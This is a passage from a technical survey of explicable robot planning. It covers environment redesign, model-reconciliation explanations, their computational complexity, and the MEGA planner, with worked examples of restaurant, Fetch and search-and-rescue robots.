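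Reading people's reactions seems to be harder. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), models interpreted only 60 per cent of 108 clips correctly when they had to rely on where people were looking. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) compared language models' questionnaire ratings with people's. The models did well at rating how engaging an interaction was but consistently failed at rating how strange it felt. Strangeness is closer to explicability than task success is, though a strange interaction is not the same as an unexpected plan.

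*RobotEQ* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a robot's behaviour is socially proper, but proper behaviour can still be unexpected. A detour through the lobby, for example, may puzzle someone who thinks the corridor is clear. None of these newer studies measures what an observer expected, so they don't show that a language model can replace people's labels. A designer could use a language model to screen plans, but would need human judgements to check it.

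### Limits of a learned score

Both methods need new data for every domain. The rover's tags don't apply in a kitchen, and the tower-building model had to learn from about 15,000 variants of its training plans, with the blocks renamed so that it wouldn't depend on particular names. It generalised from towers of three blocks to towers of up to five, but that is a small change compared with moving to a different task. For the car, the designer also had to match up actions by hand where the two models used different names.

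People also disagree. Eleven of the 20 drivers thought the car should not signal automatically as soon as it drifts from the centre of its lane, and they split just as narrowly on when to move over for a parked emergency vehicle. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the mental model. An average can hide such disagreement, because a score of 0.5 could mean that everyone found half the actions odd or that half the people found the whole plan odd. A separate model for each person would avoid this but require far more labels, and a person's expectations can also change while they watch.

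Another problem is that counting actions gives them all the same weight. A robot that breaks a window in an otherwise sensible plan of 50 actions scores 0.98.

Finally, a score doesn't show why a plan looks odd. The tags show which actions are puzzling, since people leave an action untagged when they can't explain it. But people might leave the rover's fourth move untagged because they don't know about a hidden destination, because they have the wrong map, or because the rover is malfunctioning, and the missing tag doesn't distinguish these causes.

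Some recent systems provide more information. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses a network of causes and effects to predict how competent a moving robot looks to people, and to find changes that would make it look more competent. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives the robot a list of the actions people expect after each action. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains what led to it. For instance, people expect a robot that opens a door to go through it, so a robot that turned away instead would explain why. The list contains only actions, though, so the robot still can't identify which mistaken belief made the person expect something else.

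## A restaurant robot: changing the surroundings so that the best plan is the expected one

If a robot does the same job in the same place every day, its designer can also rearrange the place. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that carries food from a restaurant's kitchen to two booths. The robot can't pass between the tables, so its best route goes around them. Customers don't know this and expect it to go through the gap.

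The robot cannot take the route that customers expect. But the restaurant can put up two barriers that visibly close the gap, so that customers expect the robot to take the route it was already taking.

Like an explanation, the barriers correct a false belief about where the robot can go. The restaurant pays for them once, whereas the robot would have to repeat an explanation to every new customer.

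Redesign can also help a robot that can behave as expected. If the office robot found boxes in the corridor every morning, a shelf for them would cut the cost of the expected route from 9 to 2 each time, so the total savings would exceed the shelf's cost of 20 on the third delivery.

### What the designer tries to minimise

For a set of changes ξ and a task that the robot repeats T times, Kulkarni and colleagues add up three terms:

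α · S_T · IE + β · C(ξ) + κ · T · C(π, M^R),

where α, β and κ are weights that the designer chooses.

- IE is the inexplicability score of the robot's plan π, and S_T adjusts it for repetition. In each version of the surroundings, the robot uses the plan with the lowest score it can achieve there.
- C(ξ) is the one-time cost of the changes.
- C(π, M^R) is what the plan costs the robot each time. Without this term, the designer could simply lock the robot in a cage, where its behaviour would be perfectly explicable and it would never deliver anything.

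If the robot has several tasks, the first and last terms use averages weighted by how often each task comes up. One set of changes may not suit every task. For example, wheels help a robot on a flat floor but not on stairs. The best solution may therefore be to redesign for some tasks and let the robot choose explicable plans for the others.

The inexplicability score depends on how much more the plan costs than the best plan in the mental model:

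IE = e^(C(π, M_h^R) − C*).

An expected plan scores 1, and a plan that fails in the mental model has an infinite score. Every action costs 1, so a route two moves longer than expected scores e² ≈ 7.39, and one four moves longer scores e⁴ ≈ 54.60.

### How customers get used to the detour

A detour is likely to surprise a customer most the first time. The model represents this with a probability of 1 − γ, at each repetition, that the customer stops paying attention to the odd behaviour. The second detour therefore counts γ times as much as the first, the third γ² times as much, and so on:

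S_T = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, the surprise from the tenth detour counts 0.39 times as much as the surprise from the first. However often the robot repeats the task, the total surprise never exceeds ten times that of the first detour. The formula doesn't discount the robot's own effort, because the tenth detour takes as much effort as the first.

This is a rough model of how people get used to something. The customer's mental model never changes, so they keep believing that the robot could use the gap, and they just mind less when it doesn't. A real customer might work out after a few visits that the robot doesn't fit. The model also leaves out trust, which may grow as the robot keeps succeeding.

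### Searching through the designs

The search starts with the unchanged surroundings, then tries single changes, pairs of changes, and so on. For each version of the surroundings, a second search finds the robot's most explicable plan for every task.

To do this, Kulkarni and colleagues merge the two models into one planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for the robot and one for the human's belief. The robot can take an action only if the action's preconditions hold in both copies, and the action then updates both. Any plan for the merged problem therefore works in both models. Because every action costs 1, the shortest such plan is also the most explicable, and an ordinary planner can find it.

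Each possible change doubles the number of designs. Six possible barriers give 2⁶ = 64 designs, and twenty would give more than a million. The search can save time by skipping changes unrelated to the actions in the robot's optimal plans or in the plans people expect.

### One delivery or ten

The restaurant demonstration used α = 1, β = 30, κ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9. Two grid cells were closed to the robot because of the tables, and the designer could put a barrier at any of the six passages into or between them. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three settings:

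- The robot serves a new customer once, always at the same booth.
- It serves a new customer once, at either booth with equal probability.
- It serves each customer up to ten times, at either booth with equal probability.

The search chose no barriers in the first two settings and two barriers in the third.

The layout below shows how this can happen. It has the same closed cells (x) and passages, but the positions of the kitchen and booths and the cost of 1 per barrier before weighting are assumptions for illustration.

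```
         column 0    column 1    column 2
row 0    kitchen        x        booth 2
row 1       .           x        booth 1
row 2       .           .           .
```

The robot has to go through row 2, which takes five moves to booth 1 and six to booth 2. Customers think it can cross the closed cells, so they expect three moves to booth 1 and two to booth 2. The scores are e² = 7.39 and e⁴ = 54.60, which average 30.99.

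With a barrier between the kitchen and the closed cell next to it, customers expect a longer trip to booth 2, of four moves. Both routes then look two moves too long, and the average score falls to 7.39. With a second barrier directly below the first, between columns 0 and 1, customers see no route shorter than the robot's, so the score falls to 1.

Over ten deliveries, S₁₀ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.51. The robot's own costs are the same with or without barriers, so the table leaves them out.

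| Barriers | Average score | Weighted barrier cost | Total for one delivery | Total for ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 0 | 30.99 | 201.87 |
| One | 7.39 | 30 | 37.39 | 78.13 |
| Two | 1.00 | 60 | 61.00 | 66.51 |

The lowest-cost design makes no changes for one delivery, adds one barrier for two to six, and adds two for seven or more. If the robot serves only booth 1, and only once, even a perfect design would lower the score by 6.39, far less than the cost of one barrier. The layout therefore gives the published result in all three settings.

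Kulkarni and colleagues say no design was worthwhile over a single step because installing barriers cost more than the inexplicability, and they point out that β is larger than α. But the result also depends on the exponential score, which penalizes long detours very heavily. If the robot in this layout served only booth 2, the first barrier would lower the score by 47 at a cost of 30, so it would be worthwhile on the first delivery.

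The single-step settings also count the full cost of the barriers against one customer, although the barriers would still be there for the next. If the robot served two new customers once each, the cost would be 61.99 without a redesign and 44.78 with one barrier. A restaurant with many first-time visitors therefore has more reason to redesign than the single-step result suggests, because the robot's unexpected behavior would surprise each of them.

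### Results on planning benchmarks

Kulkarni and colleagues then ran the method on three standard planning domains, with 20 design problems in each and three equally likely tasks per problem. They gave the human a different false belief in each domain:

- In Blocksworld, the human thinks the robot can pick up several blocks at once. The changes require it to pick a block up from the table before stacking it.
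- In the grid domain, the human thinks the robot can move diagonally. The changes rule this out at particular places.
- In Driverlog, the human thinks the robot can load and unload a truck wherever the driver is. The changes require the driver to get out first.

In practice, many of these changes might amount to telling people about a rule, so the line between redesign and explanation is thin.

This time β was only 0.25, which made changes cheap. The results for ten repetitions were as follows.

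| Domain | Inexplicability without and with changes | Plan cost without and with changes | Reduction in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 91.90, 14.20 | 8.69, 9.52 | 66% |
| Grid | 23,264, 9,479 | 24.84, 24.84 | 59% |
| Driverlog | 14.70, 8.93 | 8.45, 9.71 | 7% |

An exact search could never make the total worse, because changing nothing is one of the options, so the size of the reduction is more informative. In the grid domain, that size depends heavily on a few problems with very long detours. The standard deviation there was more than three times the mean, as one might expect from an exponential score. The Blocksworld and grid searches reached their 30-minute limit, so better designs may exist.

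The paper gives a reduction of 94 per cent for a single repetition in the grid domain. This appears to be a slip, because the total it gives for the unchanged surroundings is the one for ten repetitions. Adding up the paper's terms gives a reduction of 59 per cent.

The Driverlog changes made the robot's plans longer, which matters more as the number of repetitions grows. In a separate test on one Driverlog problem, the search chose changes for a single repetition but none for 50 at any of the four values of α from 0.5 to 1. The averages in the table show why. Over ten repetitions, the changes reduce inexplicability by 5.77 but add 3.15 in weighted plan cost, plus 0.30 for the changes themselves. Over 50, the reduction grows to only about 8.8 because people get used to the robot, while the added plan cost grows to 15.75. The restaurant's barriers avoid this problem because they don't change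 the robot's route.

### Where the method applies

Redesign is possible only in a place that somebody controls, and it would be little use to a rescue robot that enters a building once. Even in a restaurant, barriers may get in the way of waiters and customers, and the search accounts for such effects only if the designer includes them in C(ξ).

The method also needs the mental model in advance. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that developers could build a generic model of users from earlier interactions. But the search uses one mental model for each task, and a regular customer may expect a different route from a first-time visitor.

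The robot in this framework is also cooperative: it will take a suboptimal plan if people find it less surprising. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest a variant for robots that only take optimal plans. The designer would then have to consider all the optimal plans and limit how surprising the worst of them could be.

Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, apply redesign to a plan's result instead of its route. In their example, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, the lamps shatter, and the greenhouse catches fire. The robot still watered the plants, so it met the goal as the person had stated it.

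The method measures the mismatch by counting the facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces. The designer doesn't know which plan the person expects or which one the robot will follow, so the method calculates the smallest and largest possible mismatch over all valid plans. It then looks for the fewest changes to the surroundings that bring the smallest mismatch to zero and the largest within a chosen limit.

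Lowering the largest mismatch can require more changes than necessary. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would make the robot less likely to use it, but the robot could still plan to fetch it, so only removing the hose would lower the largest mismatch. Sikes and colleagues also take the human's model as given, and they evaluated the method on planning benchmarks.

### Have people tested it?

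The clearest evidence from people concerns the reverse problem, in which a program has to work out a person's goal. For *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) recorded how 200 online workers moved through small grids. The assumption that people always take a shortest path correctly predicted 71 per cent of moves in the test data, while a model trained on human moves predicted 84 per cent.

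They then used the trained model to block and unblock cells so that routes to different goals would separate early. In a second experiment with 200 workers, each person navigated either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. In the grids designed with the trained model, routes to different goals generally overlapped least, and a program could infer people's goals more accurately from the first part of their routes.

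The experiment shows that a new layout can make behaviour easier to interpret, at least for a program. It also gives some reason to doubt that customers expect the robot to take exactly the shortest route on their own map, though people may expect a robot to be more efficient than a person. *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023) proposes similar studies with a robot arm and in a warehouse, including a test of whether people find teamwork smoother in a redesigned workspace.

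A search of later work found no study in which people watched a robot before and after a redesign and rated how surprising the robot was. The nearest is part of the survey by Verma and colleagues, in which 20 people read a description of a grid and judged whether its layout suited explicable behaviour. Eleven answered correctly, about as many as guessing would produce. Fourteen then picked the right reason from a list, but by then the wording of the question had given away the answer.

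## A robot that must tuck its arm: explanation as correcting the human's model

The restaurant's barriers corrected a false belief about where the robot could go. People can also be wrong about how a robot works, and rearranging its surroundings may not correct that. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in 2017 with an example of this kind. The Fetch is a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. This isn't obvious to a person steering it, and someone who skips these steps may tip the robot over. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), a longer account of the method, includes a photograph of a Fetch whose head fractured in an accident.

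### Two models of the same robot

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. The two models have the same starting state, goal, and definitions of picking up and putting down the block. They differ in how they define moving and tucking.

| | Robot model M^R | Mental model M_h^R |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Has neither requirement |
| Tuck | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
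| Crouch | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |
| Best plan | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Pick up, move, put down |

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the human's plan costs 3. The robot's plan would also work in the mental model, but tucking the arm looks like a wasted step.

The robot can fix this with one correction, telling the human that moving requires a tucked arm. In the human's mental model, the three-action plan then fails and the robot's plan becomes optimal. The human still doesn't know that the torso has to be low, or that tucking lowers it.

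### Turning a model into a set of statements

A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan π* and the two models, where π* is optimal in M^R. To solve it by search, Chakraborti and colleagues turn each model M into a set of statements, Γ(M), which take these forms:

- The starting state contains fact f.
- The goal contains fact f.
- Action a has precondition f.
- Action a makes f true, or makes f false.
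- Action a has cost c.

"Move has precondition hand-tucked" is one such statement. It belongs to Γ(M^R) but not to Γ(M_h^R). Each edit adds or removes one statement, so an explanation is a path through possible models that starts at the mental model. The order of the edits doesn't matter, and the model update E is simply the set of them. It explains the plan if

C(π*, M̂) = C*_M̂, where M̂ = M_h^R + E.

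The general definition in the 2017 paper also accepts an update that narrows the cost gap between π* and the best plan without closing it.

An edit to the human's model may add a statement only if that statement is in the robot's model, and remove a statement only if it is not. Without this limit, the robot could pick any false statement that made its plan look good, which Chakraborti and colleagues describe as deception.

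The Fetch models differ in three statements:

- The arm rule: moving requires a tucked arm.
- The torso rule: moving requires a lowered torso.
- The tucking effect: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can give or leave out each correction, so there are 2³ = 8 possible models.

| Corrections made | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the best plan | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
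| None | 4 | 3 | No |
| Arm rule | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule | Infinite | 4 | No |
| Tucking effect | 4 | 3 | No |
| Arm rule, torso rule | Infinite | 5 | No |
| Arm rule, tucking effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso rule, tucking effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

Suppose the human knows that the robot must lower its torso before driving, but not that tucking its arm also lowers the torso. The robot's plan then fails in the human's model, because the robot seems to be driving with its torso raised.

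### What makes a good explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements:

- Completeness: the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so no alternative looks better.
- Conciseness: there are few corrections, since people find a long explanation harder to take in.
- Monotonicity: the explanation is complete, and remains so whatever further true corrections the human receives.
- Computability: the robot can find the explanation without too much work.

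They compare four types of explanation against these requirements. The last column gives the number of corrections for the Fetch.

| Type | Contents | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | All differences in the plan's own actions | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | All differences between the models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
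| Minimally complete explanation (MCE) | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic explanation (MME) | The fewest that also keep it optimal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

The plan patch is not always concise. For the Fetch, it is as long as the model patch because all three differences concern moving or tucking. It can also omit the difference that matters. In the earlier office example, the colleague is wrong about the starting state because they don't know about the boxes in the corridor, but a comparison of the actions in the robot's plan would find no difference.

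### Searching for the shortest complete explanation

To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues use A* search, which explores options in order of their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Here the options are models, and the cost is the number of corrections. For the Fetch, the search could go as follows:

1. It tests the mental model without corrections. The robot's plan costs 4 and the best plan costs 3, so the plan needs explaining.
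2. It creates three new models, each with one correction, and puts them in a queue.
3. It tests the model with the tucking effect. The human still sees no reason to tuck the arm, so the costs are still 4 and 3.
4. It tests the model with the torso rule, where the robot's plan fails.
5. It tests the model with the arm rule. Both costs are 4, so it returns this correction and stops.

After each failed test, the search queues models with one more correction. It tests every relevant model with one correction before any with two, so the first complete explanation it finds is the shortest.

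The queue grows quickly when there are many differences. The search therefore starts with corrections that concern an action in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best. Any complete explanation must include at least one such correction. Suppose the human also doesn't know that the Fetch needs a free hand to open doors. Neither plan involves a door, so this correction would affect neither, and the shorter plan would still look better.

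All corrections count equally in this search. If some are harder to explain than others, a designer can give the harder ones larger penalties and use the same algorithm.

### How a true fact can undo an explanation

Suppose the robot has explained the arm rule, and the human later reads in the manual that the torso must be low before the robot moves. The human doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they expect the robot to tuck and then crouch. The robot's plan doesn't include crouching, so it now looks impossible to the human. The explanation was complete when the robot gave it, but it is no longer enough now that the human has learned another true fact.

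An MME rules this out. In the table of eight models, it is a smallest set of corrections for which the answer is "yes" and stays "yes" however many of the remaining corrections the human learns. Chakraborti and colleagues give the torso rule and the tucking effect as their example. If the human then learns the arm rule, they have the robot's model, in which the plan is optimal. The arm rule and the tucking effect together would meet this definition equally well.

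But these two explanations differ in practice. Someone who knows only the torso rule and the tucking effect would think the robot could crouch instead of tucking its arm, since both plans cost 4. They might still wonder why it tucks, or leave its arm out if they were steering the robot. Explaining the arm rule and the tucking effect avoids this. The definition treats the two explanations as equal because it allows an alternative to look as good as the robot's plan, but not better.

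The search for an MME starts from the robot's model and removes corrections. For the Fetch, the plan fails without the tucking effect, so every MME must contain that correction and the search can skip every other model without it. The robot can safely leave out either the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both, so the largest set it can leave out has one correction and the other two form the MME.

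The guarantee covers only one plan. A different plan may need a new explanation, and an MME doesn't protect the human from false beliefs they pick up later.

### Sizes and run times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains. They made the mental models by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Domain | Differences | MCE size | MME size | MCE time (seconds) | MME time (seconds) |
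|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the MCE contained between 10 and 30 per cent of the differences. In Logistics it contained at least four of the five, so the search did little to shorten the explanation given to the human.

The papers give the rule of thumb that MCEs are smaller than MMEs, but the two were the same size in all eight Rover and Logistics problems. A lasting explanation (an MME) often required no extra corrections, although in Rover it took roughly 20 to 300 times as long to find. The MME search was faster in Logistics because removing a single correction usually made the plan suboptimal, leaving little to explore.

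The time to find an MCE rose steeply with the number of differences. One BlocksWorld problem took 18 seconds with three differences, 600 seconds with seven, and almost two hours with ten. Another problem with ten differences took only 48 seconds.

Random deletions may not resemble real misunderstandings. The simulated human never believed in an extra precondition or effect, so no explanation in these tests had to remove one.

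### Why the search is slow

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, showed that the problem itself is hard. Some explanation always exists, because the robot can give the whole model patch. The difficult question is whether one with exactly k corrections exists. For actions that all cost 1, the question has this form:

Is there an update E with k corrections such that π* works in M_h^R + E and every shorter plan fails there?

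Problems of this form ("there is an E such that for every plan …") belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, and the paper proves that this one is among the hardest in the class. For problems in the more familiar class NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but checking an explanation means ruling out every shorter plan. Under standard assumptions, finding a minimal explanation for a plan is therefore harder than finding a plan of at most the same length.

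The proof also suggests translating the question into a logical formula with "there is" and "for every" and giving it to a solver designed for such formulas. The paper leaves open whether this would be faster than A*.

Chakraborti and colleagues had already proposed an approximation that avoids the optimality test. It accepts an explanation if the corrected model passes three checks:

- The robot's plan works.
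- The robot's plan costs less than it did in the original mental model, or the plan that the human expected now fails.
- Every action in the robot's plan has a purpose: it makes something true that a later action or the goal needs, and no action in between undoes it.

The arm rule passes all three checks, but the checks can miss a third plan. Suppose the office colleague also thinks there is a shortcut through the loading bay with a cost of 4, when the robot can't get through. If the robot mentions only the boxes, the corridor plan fails and the lobby detour passes the checks with a cost of 6. The colleague would then expect the robot to use the loading bay.

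In the tests, the approximation found explanations the same size as the exact search did in ten of the twelve problems. In the other two, both in Logistics, it stopped at three corrections when a complete explanation needed five. In Logistics it took about a third as long as the exact search, but it was hardly faster in BlocksWorld or Rover.

### People rarely work out the best plan

Completeness relies on the earlier assumption that the human reasons as well as a planner. In the 2021 experiments, however, participants did not ask for an explanation in about 40 per cent of the cases where the robot's plan was suboptimal on their map.

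This is a stronger objection to the length of the explanations than to their truth or usefulness. If the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, any alternative the human thinks of either fails or costs at least as much. The human can see this without finding the best plan, as long as they can judge the alternative correctly. But to rule out every alternative, the robot may have to correct beliefs that would never have led this person to question the plan.

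The robot could require only that its plan work in the corrected model. This is easier to compute, since most versions of a related problem, repairing a model until a given plan works, are NP-complete. But it would not help with the Fetch, whose plan already works in the human's mental model. The robot would explain nothing, and the human would still wonder why it tucks its arm.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for limited reasoning instead. The human might accept any plan that comes close enough to the best one:

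C(π*, M̂) − C*_M̂ < δ.

With δ = 2, the human wouldn't question one extra action. Alternatively, the robot could assume that the human compares its plan with only a few of the best alternatives. Either way, the robot would need to estimate how well this person plans.

Another approach is to make the reasoning easier. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati simplify the model to compensate for the difference between the system's reasoning ability and the user's. *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations* represents the user's understanding as a version of the planner's model with some facts left out. For instance, a person might think only about where the Fetch and the block are, and not about the robot's posture. The explanation adds back only the detail the person needs. Finding the smallest such explanation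 is NP-hard, but a fast method that adds detail step by step came close in tests.

If the human asks about a particular alternative π̂, the robot can answer just that question. The corrected model then has to satisfy

C(π*, M̂) < C(π̂, M̂),

and the robot's plan must work in it. To check this, a computer only has to simulate two plans. A colleague who asks why the robot didn't take the corridor needs to hear about the boxes, and the robot can leave out the loading bay unless the colleague asks about it. The drawback is that the colleague may need several rounds of questions to be satisfied.

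Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, treat such rounds as the normal way to explain a plan, with the user exploring one alternative after another. The thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* applies a similar method to systems with continuous quantities. Its program turns the user's question into a change to the model, makes a new plan, and compares it with the original. Users can ask, for example, why the plan contains one action instead of another, or why an action doesn't come sooner.

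This method doesn't need a mental model, but it gives a different kind of answer. If a user asked why the Fetch tucks its arm, the program would forbid tucking and find that no plan remained. The user would learn that tucking is necessary, but not that the robot must tuck its arm before it can move. Model reconciliation would give the user that rule directly.

### When no plan exists

The same thesis extends model reconciliation to hybrid problems that have no solution. The user expects a plan but the system offers none, so there is no plan cost to compare with the optimal cost. The user may also be wrong about a quantity, such as a speed or a water level.

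The thesis's method first reconciles the two models along each path of discrete steps that could lead to the goal. It then uses linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, to test whether the continuous quantities allow the path. If they don't, it looks for an irreducible infeasible set, which is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together but could be if any one of them were removed.

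Suppose a warehouse robot has to travel 300 metres, can drive at no more than 1 metre per second, and has enough battery for 240 seconds. These constraints conflict only when all three apply. A user who thought the robot could drive at 2 metres per second would need only the correct speed limit to see why there is no plan.

The thesis tested this on models of warehouse automation and water-level monitoring. Its second way of explaining unsolvable problems is to find waypoints that any solution would have to pass and check whether the system can reach them. For solvable problems, *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, by Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, uses methods from logic to cover hybrid systems.

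### Asking a language model which changes are likely

The search for an MCE treats all explanations of the same length as equally good, but a person may find some more plausible or natural than others. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) examined whether a language model could make this kind of judgement.

They tested explanations only indirectly. They took solvable planning problems, deleted one to four facts from each starting state, and looked for changes that would repair each problem. One version accepted a repair that allowed any plan to work, while the other, which is closer to explanation, required a particular plan to work again.

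The researchers decided in advance which changes were reasonable. If furniture and walls blocked a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, it was reasonable to move a chair but not to remove a wall. They tested three methods, one that used the language model alone and two that combined it with search. The table shows GPT-4's results on about 560 problems in which a particular plan had to work.

| What GPT-4 did | Repairs that worked | Repairs that worked and were reasonable |
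|---|---|---|
| Proposed the changes by itself | 493 | 264 |
| Ranked possible changes before the search | 375 | 278 |
| Chose among repairs that the search had found | 258 | 164 |

The last row adds up the paper's figures for the five domains, because its published totals (170 and 110) don't match them.

Caglar and colleagues conclude that the language model did better alone than in combination with search. In their table, it produced more working repairs alone, but a slightly higher number of reasonable repairs when it ranked the changes first. Of the working repairs, 74 per cent were reasonable with ranking and 54 per cent without. When any plan was acceptable, the domain figures for choosing among the search's repairs add up to 464 working repairs, compared with 399 for GPT-4 alone. However, the published total for choosing among the search's repairs is only 198, so it's unclear which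 method was better.

Some of the limits were technical, since the search often ran out of time or memory and some problems exceeded GPT-4's limit of about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words). GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5 at finding working repairs, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

The need for a separate check is likely to last longer. A language model can suggest a plausible change that doesn't make the plan work, and Caglar and colleagues recommend running a plan validator on its suggestions. In model reconciliation, a correction must also be true in the robot's model. A language model that invented plausible corrections could make a robot's false explanations more convincing. It would be safer to have the language model rank corrections that are true in the robot's model.

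### Explanations that people can act on

*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, places this work in a wider setting. Planners usually reason within a fixed model, but the thesis holds that a program should also be able to question and change its model. It uses language models to guide the search towards more plausible model updates, and it extends explanations to the intentions of the system's designers.

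The thesis also introduces "actionable reconciliation explanations", which combine model reconciliation with an older technique called excuse generation. An excuse is a change to the situation that would make an impossible task possible. The combination is meant to help users influence what the system does as well as understand it. In the office example, the robot could tell the colleague that boxes are blocking the corridor and that it would use the corridor if somebody moved them. The colleague could then correct their belief or move the boxes. The Fetch's operator can only correct their belief, because the robot can't drive safely with its arm out.

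## A search-and-rescue robot: choosing between a longer route and a longer explanation

The Fetch in the last example chose a plan first and then looked for the shortest explanation of it. A robot that does this may pick a plan that is hard to explain when an equally good one would need fewer corrections. It also never considers a slightly worse plan that would need hardly any explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore developed MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), a planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together. They published a revised account as *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019).

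MEGA looks for a plan π and a model update E that meet two conditions:

- π works in the robot model M^R.
- π is optimal in the updated mental model, M_h^R + E.

Among all such pairs, it chooses the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C*),

where |E| is the number of corrections and C* is the cost of the best plan in the robot model. The second term counts only the extra cost that the robot could have avoided. The weight α is the number of corrections that are worth making to save one unit of plan cost.

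Suppose the robot has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Cost to the robot | Corrections needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| C | 15 | 0 | 5α |

If α is below 1/3, plan C has the lowest score and the robot conforms fully. Between 1/3 and 1, the robot chooses plan B, which combines a partial detour with a partial explanation. Above 1, it takes plan A, its own best plan, and explains everything. A robot that fixed its plan first would only consider plan A.

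Adding the two costs this way can rule out reasonable compromises. A fourth plan that cost 11.5 and needed two corrections would score 2 + 1.5α, which is not the lowest score for any α. But it would be the best choice for a robot whose radio link allowed only two messages.

### Searching for the plan and the explanation together

MEGA's search works like the search for an MCE, except that it makes new plans in each model instead of testing a fixed one. With the plans above and three differences between the models, it could go as follows:

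1. It finds the optimal plans in the uncorrected mental model, discards any that the robot can't carry out, and keeps the one that costs the robot least. This is plan C, with a score of 5α.
2. It tries each correction by itself. One of them makes plan B optimal, with a score of 1 + 2α. The other two change nothing, so plan C now scores 1 + 5α.
3. It tries the corrections in pairs and finds no better score.
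4. It makes all three corrections. Plan A is now optimal in the updated mental model as well as in the robot's own, so the search stops and returns the pair with the lowest score so far.

It can stop at this point because every remaining model needs at least as many corrections, and plan A already has no extra cost.

If α is high enough, MEGA returns an optimal plan for the robot with the shortest explanation that any of its optimal plans allows. Setting α to the total number of differences between the models is always enough, as long as plan costs are whole numbers. If α is zero, MEGA returns a plan that needs as few corrections as possible, whatever the plan costs. (A tiny positive α is safer, since it makes the planner choose the cheaper of two plans with equally short explanations.)

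The stopping rule doesn't depend on α, so one search is enough for every value. If the radio link got worse during a mission, the robot could keep its list of plans and explanations and score them again.

Finding every optimal plan in every model takes a long time, so Chakraborti and colleagues tested a faster version, MEGA-approx, which finds only one optimal plan per model. Suppose a corrected map shows two equally short routes, one of which is actually blocked. If the planner finds the blocked route first, MEGA-approx rejects the map and moves on to maps with more corrections. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their book that explanations from MEGA-approx may therefore be longer than necessary.

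### Clearing rubble or explaining a new passage

In the published demonstration, a Fetch robot has to take a picture inside a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The commander expects it to go from point p1 to p8, but immovable rubble blocks that passage. Collapsed walls have opened a new way through p6, p7 and p5, which is now the robot's best route. The robot could also use the corridor between p2 and p3 if it cleared some rubble first.

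| α | What the robot does | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Clears the rubble between p2 and p3 | p1–p8 is blocked |
| High | Takes the new way | p1–p8 is blocked, p6–p7 is open, p7–p5 is open |

If clearing the rubble costs d more than taking the new way, the two plans score 1 + αd and 3 respectively, so the robot switches to the new way at α = 2/d. Both plans need some explanation, because the robot can't take the route the commander expects. Earlier explicable planning methods would have found only the plan closest to that route, without the correction the commander needs to make sense of the plan.

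One correction is enough for the first plan only if the commander already knows about the rubble between p2 and p3. Otherwise, clearing the rubble would look like an unnecessary step.

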